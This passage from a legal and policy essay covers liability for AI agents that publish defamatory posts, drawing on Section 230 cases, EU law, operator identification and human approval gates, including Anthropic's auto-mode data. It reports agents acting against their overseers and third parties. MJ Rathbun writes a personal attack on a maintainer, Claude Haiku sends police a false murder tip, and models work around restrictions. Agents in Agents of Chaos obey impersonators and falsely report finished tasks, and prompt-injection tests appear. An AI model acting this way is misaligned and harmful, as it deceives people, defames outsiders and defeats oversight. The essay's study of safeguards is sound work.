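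But GitHub can name the operator, a person who set up the agent and asked for the blog, and who is therefore at least partly responsible for what it wrote. GitHub's terms of service support this, since they allow automated "machine accounts" only if a human accepts the terms and takes responsibility for the account. Courts have also looked for the person behind the software. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that, under the federal hacking law, it is a person, not an AI tool, who "accesses" a computer, though it may be hard to tell which person.

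The objection is therefore strong only if nobody is responsible for creating the post. In that case, a literal reading would take away the host's protection because the people who built and ran the agent had escaped responsibility. A court would probably avoid that odd result, and even if it didn't, the plaintiff would still have to prove the host was at fault.

Section 230 protects a host less if the host must spend years in court proving that it applies. In *California v. Meta*, decided in August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it this protection. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services without Meta's money will now have more reason to take posts down when somebody threatens to sue. That may help a person whom an agent has defamed, but it may also help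 someone who objects to an accurate post.

### The operator as a "user"

Because the clause also protects users, an operator might try to rely on it. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), Ilena Rosenthal had posted on internet newsgroups an article by someone else that accused a Canadian doctor of stalking a radio producer. The plaintiffs said she had kept republishing such material after being warned that it was false. The California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected her as a user, even though she had chosen to post the article.

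Rosenthal could point to a person who had written the article before she saw it, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator would have to point to the company whose model composed the attack. That company is an entity, but it must also have "provided" the text. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit limited "provided" to material that somebody hands over in circumstances suggesting it is meant for the internet. An operator might pass this test, because model companies know that customers publish what their models write.

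The operator would have more trouble denying that it helped create the post. *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) concerned a website that matched people looking for shared housing. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and fair housing groups sued it for discrimination. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the site had contributed materially to what was allegedly unlawful. It held that the site had helped develop the answers it required, so it had no immunity for them. The site kept its immunity for an "Additional Comments" box, where users could write whatever they liked.

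MJ Rathbun's operator could compare the instruction to blog with the open box at Roommates.com, since the operator did not ask for false statements about anyone. But other people filled in that box, and no other person wrote the agent's post. The operator had also told the agent to hold strong opinions and resist bullying by humans, which plausibly contributed to the attack. A court is unlikely to accept that someone who commissions a text for a website they control is only passing it on. The court in *Barrett* acknowledged that broad immunity had troubling consequences, but the injured person could still sue the original source. If the operator were immune, the only source left would be the company that made the model, which had never heard of Shambaugh.

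Some operators would have a good defence. If an agent reposts other people's articles unchanged, Section 230 gives its operator more protection than a bookshop has, because it applies even if the operator knows an article is false. An operator could also be immune if an outsider hijacked the agent and supplied the words. Summaries are riskier for the operator. Villanueva cites *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which the Fourth Circuit let claims proceed against a company that had allegedly made public records inaccurate through its own processing.

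### The developer and the ruling on Meta's advertisements

The textual argument for protecting model companies is that Section 230 covers providers of software that can "analyze" or "digest" content and "reorganize" it, and a language model arguably does this with its training data and a user's request. The lawyer Jess Miers, quoted by GZERO Media, argues that the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", so users should be responsible for it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it does not cover a chatbot's output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Cox has the better case when a model invents an accusation, because there was no earlier accusation to digest or reorganize.

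The closest ruling so far is the March 2026 decision in *Bouck v. Meta*, which concerns advertising. People had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The scammers had allegedly used a Meta tool that rewrites advertisements with generative AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the decision, including an experiment by a Reuters journalist who asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool added "steady weekly income with our proven system". Chief Judge Richard Seeborg wrote that such language would not have existed without the scammers' inspiration but was "still the creation of Meta". He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

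On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms spread advertisements the scammers had made. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model repeats word for word but not new text it generates. On that reading, a model company would have no immunity for the attack on Shambaugh. The scammers in *Bouck* had also helped create the advertisements, so the ruling implies that an operator and a model company can both be content providers for the same post, and that neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

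*Bouck* is a trial court's ruling on unproven allegations. In June Seeborg dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it, so it will not lead to a trial on who wrote the advertisements. Companies also disagree about whether to use Section 230 as a defence. When Google moved to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit, the Delaware Superior Court considered its arguments on damages, publication and actual malice, but none on Section 230. According to the California Assembly's *AR117*, a resolution introduced in the 2025–26 session, other technology companies have begun to claim this immunity in court for their own chatbots.

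The OpenClaw project has a better argument against liability than a model company does, because its program carried text it did not write. But the project would have to persuade a court that a program people run on their own computers counts as an online service. If lines from its personality guide helped provoke the attack, Shambaugh could argue that the project was partly responsible.

### Sites built for agents

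Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, so its posts may be text that no person has read. The law firm Morrison & Foerster's *Social Links* (2026) sets out the argument that Moltbook's immunity under Section 230 is weaker than an ordinary site's. Software is not a "person or entity", so there may be no other content provider. If the site built and deployed the agents, it is arguably responsible in part for their posts. A plaintiff could then sue over the decision to build a machine that produces such speech, instead of the failure to remove a post. Courts have allowed some design claims against social networks. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court let the state's attorney general sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, 2026).

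This argument works best against a site that runs its own agents. Outsiders operate Moltbook's agents, mostly on OpenClaw, so Moltbook can name those operators as the other providers, just as GitHub can. A plaintiff would need to show that the site had influenced what the agents wrote. Early on, Moltbook gave agents a file with instructions to return every few hours for new ones, which the model then read along with its operator's instructions. Under *Roommates.com*, a general invitation to post would probably not count against the site, but an instruction to expose the worst behaviour of named programmers would.

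Moltbook could also reply that it cannot tell agents from people. A person can copy the commands that agents use to post, and the site cannot reliably detect this. If immunity depended on whether software had written a post, Moltbook would be protected for some posts and not for others, with no way to tell which. That is a good reason not to use this test. The argument doesn't help a site that supplies the model or steers the agents, because the site knows it has done so. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and if it offered its own models to write the posts there, *Bouck* could be cited against it.

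That month, according to the newsletter AI News, Moltbook changed its terms to make users solely responsible for what their agents do. The terms may help Moltbook recover money from an operator, but they do not bind an injured outsider.

### Removal after a complaint

US law requires hosts to act on some complaints. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from copyright claims. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that in June 2026 senators advanced a bill that would require the removal of unauthorised AI deepfakes. None of these measures would cover a written attack like the one on Shambaugh unless it copied his work.

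States have little room to fill the gap. California required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, but in August 2025 a federal judge ruled that the requirement violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Even winning a lawsuit against the author may not force the host to remove the post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a San Francisco lawyer had won a default judgment over reviews on Yelp, and the trial judge ordered Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court overturned the order against Yelp. Three of the seven justices relied on Section 230, and a fourth relied mainly on the lawyer not having made Yelp a party to the case. Many hosts still remove posts voluntarily when they see a judgment against the author.

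Some members of Congress want to repeal Section 230 altogether. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham would end it two years after the bill became law, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Durbin's office. A House bill would end it on 31 December 2026, but PolicySoup's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* lists the bill as still in committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI bill combines repeal with liability shared between developers and deployers, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. After repeal, a host that ignored Shambaugh's complaint could be liable as a distributor, and one that moderated its site might again count as a publisher.

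Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for content its users store as long as it does not know the content is illegal. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it stays protected only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. Every host must give people a way to report illegal content. A report establishes knowledge only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

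A complaint that the agent had called Shambaugh insecure would probably not meet that standard, but one that identified an invented event and linked to the real record might. Even then, GitHub would lose only its protection, and Shambaugh would still have to win a claim under national defamation law. The act does not require hosts to monitor everything they store. The protection does not apply when a user acts under the host's authority or control, which would matter for a site that runs its own agents.

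The *Zeran* court's worry about excessive removal applies here too, because a host risks more by keeping a doubtful post than by deleting it. The EU partly addresses this by requiring hosts to give users reasons for a removal and all but the smallest platforms to hear appeals.

For personal data, the EU's Court of Justice has required more than removal after a complaint. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), an unknown person had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace saying that a woman offered sexual services. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint. The court still held that data protection law required the site to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to check who was placing them. If courts extend this beyond marketplaces, a site could be liable when an agent invents a story about someone's health or sex life, even if the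 site removes the post promptly.

### Finding an anonymous operator

In the US, the injured person usually has to sue the operator, and so must first identify them. Zeran never sued the person who posted the T-shirt advertisements, and he blamed AOL for keeping records too poor to identify that person. A plaintiff today can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena ordering the host to hand over its records. Section 230 generally doesn't prevent this, because requiring a host to supply records doesn't hold it liable as a publisher.

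The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so most courts examine the claim before they order a site to identify a poster. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court required the plaintiff to try to notify the poster, quote the exact statements, state a valid claim and support each part of it with evidence. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the plaintiff's need for the name against the poster's right to anonymity. The Delaware Supreme Court dropped this balancing step in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) but required enough evidence to take the case to trial. Courts in some states require less.

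An anonymous poster had accused Patrick Cahill, a town councillor, of paranoia and "obvious mental deterioration". He lost because the court thought no reasonable reader would take the accusations as fact. Shambaugh would face the same difficulty with the remarks about his ego and insecurity. He would also have little evidence of the operator's carelessness until he learned who the operator was and how they had set up the agent. *Cahill* partly allows for this by requiring evidence only on matters within the plaintiff's control.

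An operator who opposed the subpoena would be defending the post as their own speech, because the right to speak anonymously belongs to speakers, and would later argue that they had never seen it. US procedure allows inconsistent defences, and the operator could say they had expressed themselves through the persona file. But a judge using the *Dendrite* test might give less weight to the anonymity of someone who denies being the speaker.

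If the court grants the subpoena, GitHub might be able to supply an email address, login times and the IP addresses the account connected from. An IP address usually identifies only an internet provider or a company that rents out computers, so the plaintiff needs a second subpoena to get a customer's name. Companies delete old logs, and many states allow only a year to sue for defamation, so delay can end the case. MJ Rathbun's operator used separate accounts and an isolated virtual machine. If they paid for the models with their own card, the model companies could probably identify them. An operator who ran a downloaded model at home and hid the connection would leave far fewer records.

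The activity data that Shambaugh published do not reveal who owned the software. When he asked the operator to come forward, he told anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account without revealing their name.

### Proposals to identify agents

Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and would require platforms to enforce them. Labeling a post as written by an AI agent would help readers judge it, but each agent also needs an identifier that leads to a person or company, so that the injured person knows whom to sue.

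*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes a register that ties every AI system to at least one identified legal person. It notes that the technical standards agents now use can establish that an agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. The proposed system would also attach legal rules to each agent and check its actions against them as it works. If GitHub accepted only registered agents, Shambaugh could send one subpoena to the register instead of tracing IP addresses. The register could keep names confidential until a court had applied a test like the one in *Cahill*.

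Registration is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. GitHub already requires a human to be responsible for each machine account, but opening an account takes little more than a working email address. Moltbook asks owners to claim their agents through an X account, which may be anonymous. In March 2026 it listed about 110,000 agents verified this way, although early reports had described millions of agent accounts.

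An operator can also skip registration and let the agent pose as a person. To prevent this, a site would have to verify everybody, which would take anonymity away from people with good reasons for it. A US law requiring such checks would face a serious constitutional challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A private site has more freedom, and it could limit checks to accounts that behave like software. Posting day and night for 59 hours would be an obvious reason to check an account, but MJ Rathbun published its attack after eight hours.

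## Does human approval before posting catch harmful posts?

Registering agents would help an injured person find the operator, but only after a post had done its harm. Requiring human approval could prevent that harm if the software asks before publishing that particular post and shows the reviewer its text, and the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. Most of the 2026 figures on how well this works come from Anthropic and concern coding agents. Nobody seems to have measured how many defamatory posts human reviewers stop, so the answer has to be inferred from similar tasks.

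### What agents ask before acting

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has the best-documented approval system. It is a reasonable comparison for MJ Rathbun because it too runs commands on a computer, which is how MJ Rathbun published. Under the original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative", the agent had to ask before it wrote any file or ran any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Users who tired of these requests could start the program with a setting that skipped them all and had the word "dangerously" in its name.

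Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user had already chosen another mode. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Users can also return to manual approval with a keystroke. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

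Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the checking model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It has more than 20 default rules for what to block, including destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and skipping the review of shared systems. If an agent running unattended collects too many blocks, the program shuts it down because there is nobody to ask.

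None of the groups of rules that Anthropic lists covers false statements about people. The check did once stop an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. The problem there was the destination, whereas MJ Rathbun sent its attack to a website that its operator wanted it to update. The rule against skipping review might have stopped the attack if the agent sent it straight to the main copy of the site, but it would have stopped a harmless post about a bug fix for the same reason. Users can add their own rules, so an operator could tell the checking model to block text that criticises a named person.

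Other developers set different rules for when an agent needs approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic review mode and a mode with full access. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which works in a browser, in July 2025. It said the agent would ask before taking actions with real consequences, such as purchases, and would require the user to watch while it sent email. OpenClaw's default advice to ask before posting is only a line in a text file.

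A request for approval may also fail to show what the agent is about to publish. MJ Rathbun saved its post as a file and then uploaded it with a separate command. An operator who had to approve only the upload would have seen a command much like the one for every earlier post. An approval request for public writing needs to show the final text, the account and the destination together, just before publication.

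### How often people say yes

In its engineering article on auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't by themselves prove that users were careless, because most requests concern harmless commands. If one in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, which is a better sign that they pay little attention to the requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, and users see far fewer plans than requests to run a command. Some users surely reject plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. An operator might therefore do better to review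 an agent's proposed subjects for the week, and then its riskier drafts, than to approve each upload.

Many people also set the tool to skip approval requests. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands to run without asking, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had either used the mode that skips requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off.

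People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of its turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong.

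Interrupting an agent while it works is a sensible way to supervise programming, because a user can usually undo a bad edit before anyone else sees it. It is less suitable for posts, because someone has to be watching and interrupt before publication to prevent harm. The agent MJ Rathbun worked for 59 hours, through three nights, and its operator had told it not to ask.

The February report also covers nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them overall, 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are approximate because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see what checks customers had added in their own systems.

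If only 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, it could stop for approval before each one and still do more than 99% of its work without interruption. The share would be much higher for an agent whose main job is to post. Designers would also have to count a blog post as irreversible, because readers will remember it even if the operator deletes it.

### How well reviewers spot danger

Anthropic wanted to find out whether people notice a bad request, so it had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

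Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught six that it had let through, so adding them to the automatic check would have raised the total to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point. Testers also got worse as they handled more requests, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more. The automatic check did equally well throughout.

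Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with its own product, and the study's design probably affected the results. The testers didn't have their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. An operator whose name is on a blog has more reason to pay attention. But even if real operators caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

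Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious damage that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

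Reviewers could be better or worse at catching harmful posts than dangerous commands. A personal attack like the one on Shambaugh is easy to recognise, whereas a dangerous command may differ from a safe one by a few characters. But a reviewer can't tell whether a sentence such as "he rejected two similar changes last year" is true without looking it up.

People often don't check a claim when the text is fluent. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave Boston Consulting Group consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using interview notes and a spreadsheet. About 84% of those working without AI reached the right answer, against 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4, although the answer was in the materials they were given. Psychologists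 call such undue trust in a machine's output "automation bias". The consultants were well-paid professionals working on one problem, whereas someone approving posts may have a whole queue to get through.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did, because they had grown used to answering "no". If an agent defames somebody once in thousands of posts, its reviewer will similarly have grown used to approving them. Judging a sentence is different from looking for a tool, so the size of the effect may differ, but an operator should still expect reviewers to miss a larger share of harmful posts when those posts are rare.

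Automatic checks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history. A court would face a similar problem deciding whether an instruction to blog authorised an attack. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

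### The Philadelphia police tip

Instead of requiring approvals, an operator might write down what the agent must not do. Anthropic tried this with one of its own models, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test on real websites. The model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and sending anything "destructive", but did not mention submitting forms.

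At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings, and submitted the form for a real case. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," named a street from the page, and invited the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of the killer. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model left no name or contact details.

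Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police about it on Wednesday 7 October, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic disclosed the incident two days later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

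Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and the other identified cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the tip's effect, but only because the spam filter blocked it. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, or the victim's family might have heard that a witness had come forward.

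The instructions failed because they listed specific acts and left everything else open. A false murder tip is arguably "destructive", but a model could reasonably take that word to mean deleting or damaging data, as programmers usually do. MJ Rathbun's persona file had the same structure, with two prohibitions followed by a line that permitted everything else. Such lists can include only the dangers their writers have thought of. Requiring human approval for every outgoing form would have covered the false tip even if nobody had foreseen that the model might submit a form on a police website.

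More careful wording might not have been enough either. In a separate incident in the same report, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. This may be the case Stan describes, citing the New York Times, in which Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its report came from "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Software that blocks a form from being sent until a person approves it does not depend on the model stopping by itself.

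A reviewer who read the tip would easily have caught it, since a language model cannot have seen anyone on a Philadelphia street. Staying alert would have been harder. A model working through random webpages probably encounters many search boxes and newsletter sign-ups for every police form, and a reviewer approving every submission would soon be like the testers who had already seen 50 requests.

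The case is also evidence against relying on logs. Anthropic built the model, ran the test and had complete records, yet took ten weeks to find the tip. A hobbyist is unlikely to do better. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has also begun changing how it trains its models.

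### Agents that take orders from strangers

The tip came from an agent acting on its own, but outsiders can also induce agents to send harmful messages. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., February 2026) describes two weeks of experiments in which 20 researchers interacted with AI agents that had their own email and chat accounts and could run commands. Some researchers made ordinary requests, and others tried to manipulate the agents. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners. When somebody posed as one agent's owner, the agent sent its contacts a made-up accusation about a named person.

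The paper describes 11 chosen cases, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens, but it shows how an approval step can fail even if the operator pays attention. If the agent asks for approval in a chat and can't tell its owner from an impersonator, the impersonator can approve the post. The software therefore has to collect approval through a channel that outsiders can't reach, such as a logged-in page.

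Some of the agents also reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. If an operator approves an agent's summary, such as "a short reply to the maintainer", the agent may send something quite different. The surrounding software should therefore show the operator the text and recipients taken directly from the pending command.

Newer models resist manipulation better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read, using 72 scenarios and trying each ten times. No attempt succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's automatic review. Most of the Claude models' resistance came from their training, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with no check in place. The attacks aimed at theft, fraud and similar harms, so the results are weak evidence about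 whether an agent will write something cruel on its own initiative, as MJ Rathbun apparently did.

### Two hundred posts a day

An agent that answers comments around the clock might produce 200 posts a day. An operator who spent 30 seconds approving each one would need

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

every day, or nearly 12 hours a week. Thirty seconds is enough for a short comment but not for the attack on Shambaugh, which takes about five minutes to read, or for checking anything.

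Reading every post might also catch few of the harmful ones. If the operator matched Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of harmful posts among the first 50 each day and 5% among the remaining 150, 100 minutes of daily reading would stop an average of 8%, or about one in 12. The testers were reviewing commands, so their rates may not apply to prose, and a motivated operator would probably do better. But the earlier estimate of when review is worth its cost assumed that a reviewer catches half. At the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, reading everything would be worth its cost only if more than one post in about 2,700 were defamatory, instead of one in 10,000.

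Reading only the posts that name a person is a much better use of the operator's time. If one post in 20 names someone, the operator has ten to read, which takes five minutes at the same speed. The operator could instead keep spending 100 minutes a day and give each of the ten posts ten minutes, long enough to open the sources and compare them with what the agent wrote. Reading so few posts also keeps the operator out of the range where Anthropic's testers did worst.

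Some programmers already reserve manual approval for messages their agents send to other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding because he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out.

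A filter for names would have caught the attack on Shambaugh but not the Philadelphia tip, which named nobody. It would also miss a post about "the maintainer who closed my request", whom anyone who follows the project could identify. The rule should therefore cover people whom readers could recognise, and anything sent to the police, an employer or a public authority. Software can check the destination, but a model has to judge whether readers could recognise someone from the text, and the model will sometimes be wrong.

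Automated screening can check all 200 posts without fatigue, but it may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one post in 20,000 is defamatory, and a screening model performs as Anthropic's check did on commands, catching 83% of the defamatory posts and wrongly flagging 0.4% of the others. Over 100 days, the agent writes 20,000 posts, and the model flags about 80 harmless ones and probably the defamatory one. On average, only about one alarm in 100 is real. An operator who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

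Screening only the posts about people reduces this problem. The agent writes 1,000 of these in the same 100 days, and the model wrongly flags about four. About one alarm in six is then real, and the operator examines around five posts in total. These figures are optimistic, because a model can detect an accusation of bribery but cannot determine whether it is true. It would have to flag true accusations as well as false ones, which would produce more alarms. Even with ten times as many, the operator would examine fewer than one post every two days.

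The remaining option is a delay. The agent puts each post in a queue, and the software publishes it after, say, 12 hours unless the operator objects. The operator can ignore the queue on a busy day and read it all at one sitting, though replies in a live discussion would arrive too late to be useful. Unlike an approval gate, a delay lets a draft go out if nobody responds to it. An operator who tells an agent "you respond, dont ask me" would probably have let the attack on Shambaugh through. A 12-hour delay would have held the Philadelphia tip until the next morning, but this would have helped only if somebody had checked the queue.

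| Gate | Reading per day | Attack on Shambaugh | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every post | 100 minutes | The operator gets a draft but may approve it out of habit | The same |
| Approve posts that name a person | 5 minutes | The operator gets it as one of about ten drafts | Goes out, since it names nobody |
| Automated screening | A few flagged posts | Stopped only if the rules cover attacks on people | Stopped only if the rules cover reports to the police |
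| Delay before posting | None required | Appears unless the operator looks in time | Goes out unless somebody looks in time |

Operators can combine these approaches. Routine comments could go out at once, posts about people could go through a screening model and wait for approval if it flags them, and messages to public authorities could always wait for approval. A company with more staff can leave the review until the work is finished. Adobe, for example, lets agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in auto mode, then gives its engineers the finished changes to review instead of every command that produced them.

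An operator can also test whether human approval works. Airports test their screeners by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags, and Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test by swapping in a dangerous command. An operator could have the software add an invented accusation to the queue every week or two and block it from being published. If the reviewer approves it, the operator knows that the queue is too long or that nobody is reading it.

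## Should the law require approval before an agent posts?

Operators can already install approval gates, but MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask, and probably broke no law by doing so. A legislature that wanted people to read more of what agents publish could require approval for every public act or only for risky ones. It could also leave the choice to operators and rely on lawsuits to make them careful, or accept that nobody will read some posts and require a label that tells readers so. In their simplest versions, these policies would work as follows:

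| Policy | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every public act | The operator, using a gate that the developer supplies | Any text or form the agent sends to the public or to a stranger | A post with no matching approval in the records |
| Approval for risky acts | The developer, who has to build the gate, and an operator who switches it off | An accusation, a large payment or another act that the law counts as risky | A risky act, and software that did not stop for consent |
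| Liability alone | Whoever tort law makes responsible | Harm to somebody | The usual elements of the claim, including fault |
| Disclosure | The operator | Publishing AI-written text that nobody has properly reviewed | An unlabelled post, and proof that software wrote it |

### Approval for every public act

If the law required approval for every public act, nobody would have to decide in advance which posts were dangerous. The same rule would have applied to the attack on Shambaugh and to the false tip sent to the Philadelphia police. A regulator could check compliance by comparing the agent's posts with the operator's approvals.

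Some open-source projects have rules of this sort. According to HIIG, matplotlib had just adopted one after a flood of poor AI-generated submissions, requiring every code contribution to have a human contact who could take responsibility for the changes. MJ Rathbun had no such contact, so Shambaugh closed its request. Other projects go further. NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting code by themselves and requires a human to check it first. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool for packaging web code, covers text as well as code. Contributors must read everything a language model has produced before they ask anyone else to review it, and the contributor "is always the author". The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, bans contributions by agents altogether in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* because no human remains involved after the initial prompt.

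Maintainers can enforce these rules without proof. If they suspect that nobody has read a submission, they can close it or question the contributor, and webpack expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their work. A state would need evidence to fine an operator, and an operator who clicked "approve" 200 times without reading would have records showing that every post was approved.

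A project's rules also apply only on its own pages. Matplotlib could refuse the agent's code, but it had no control over the agent's website, where the attack appeared. Only a law could have required approval there, and that law would also have covered every harmless post about a bug fix.

### Approval for risky acts

A narrower law would require approval only when a mistake could do serious damage. Yao proposes something similar as a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which courts would use to decide whether a developer had designed an agent with reasonable care. It has four parts:

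- Constraint verification gates: before a high-risk act, the agent has to describe what it plans to do and get confirmation. An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- Epistemic transparency: when somebody might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface has to show how certain the advice is and where it came from.
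- Runtime grounding: during long tasks, the agent has to check that it is still pursuing the user's goals. It might do this by asking for its permissions again or by checking sources before it states a fact.
- Forensic logging: whoever controls the records has to keep a tamper-evident history of prompts, commands and approvals.

Three of these duties are relevant to the attack on Shambaugh. An approval requirement would have sent the draft to the operator before it was posted, and a check of sources might have exposed the invented events. A reliable log would have shown whether the operator ordered the attack.

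Yao argues that courts could apply the standard without expert knowledge of machine learning. A plaintiff would have to show that a particular feature was missing, which they could do from the code, the interface and the logs. That is much easier than showing that a company trained its model badly. The standard would also supply the specific precaution that Mark Walters could not name in his suit against OpenAI.

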